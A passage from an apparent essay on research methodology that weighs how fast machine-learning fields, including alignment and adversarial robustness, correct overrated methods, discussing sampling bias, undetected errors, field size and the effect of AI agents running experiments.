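Eight booms are too few to separate the effects of tests, baselines, money and field size, and they are not a random sample. People remember a boom when somebody has written a striking paper about its failure. The sample omits popular methods from both fields that faded quietly or that deserved their popularity.

Errors that nobody has found are a more serious omission. Suppose two fields each have ten overrated methods. Researchers in the first field test all ten, each after two years. Researchers in the second test four after one year and never test the other six. A table of known corrections would show a wait of two years for the first field and one year for the second, so the worse field would look twice as fast. Alignment is more likely to resemble the second field, because some of its most important claims concern hidden goals or systems that do not exist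 yet. A method for those problems could be popular for ten years and never appear in the table.

The fields also differ in age and size. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples existed when RobustBench appeared, while far fewer people worked on contrast-consistent search. The same delay in correction wastes much more work in the larger field, but a large field also has more people who might notice a mistake, and an older one has had time to learn from its earlier booms.

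AI systems can now run experiments themselves, which is changing how long corrections take in both fields. Agents like Anthropic's automated researchers could have organised the thousands of training runs in the metric-learning comparison far sooner than a small group of academics. They would have done less to speed up the correction of contrast-consistent search, because the slow part there was thinking of the test.
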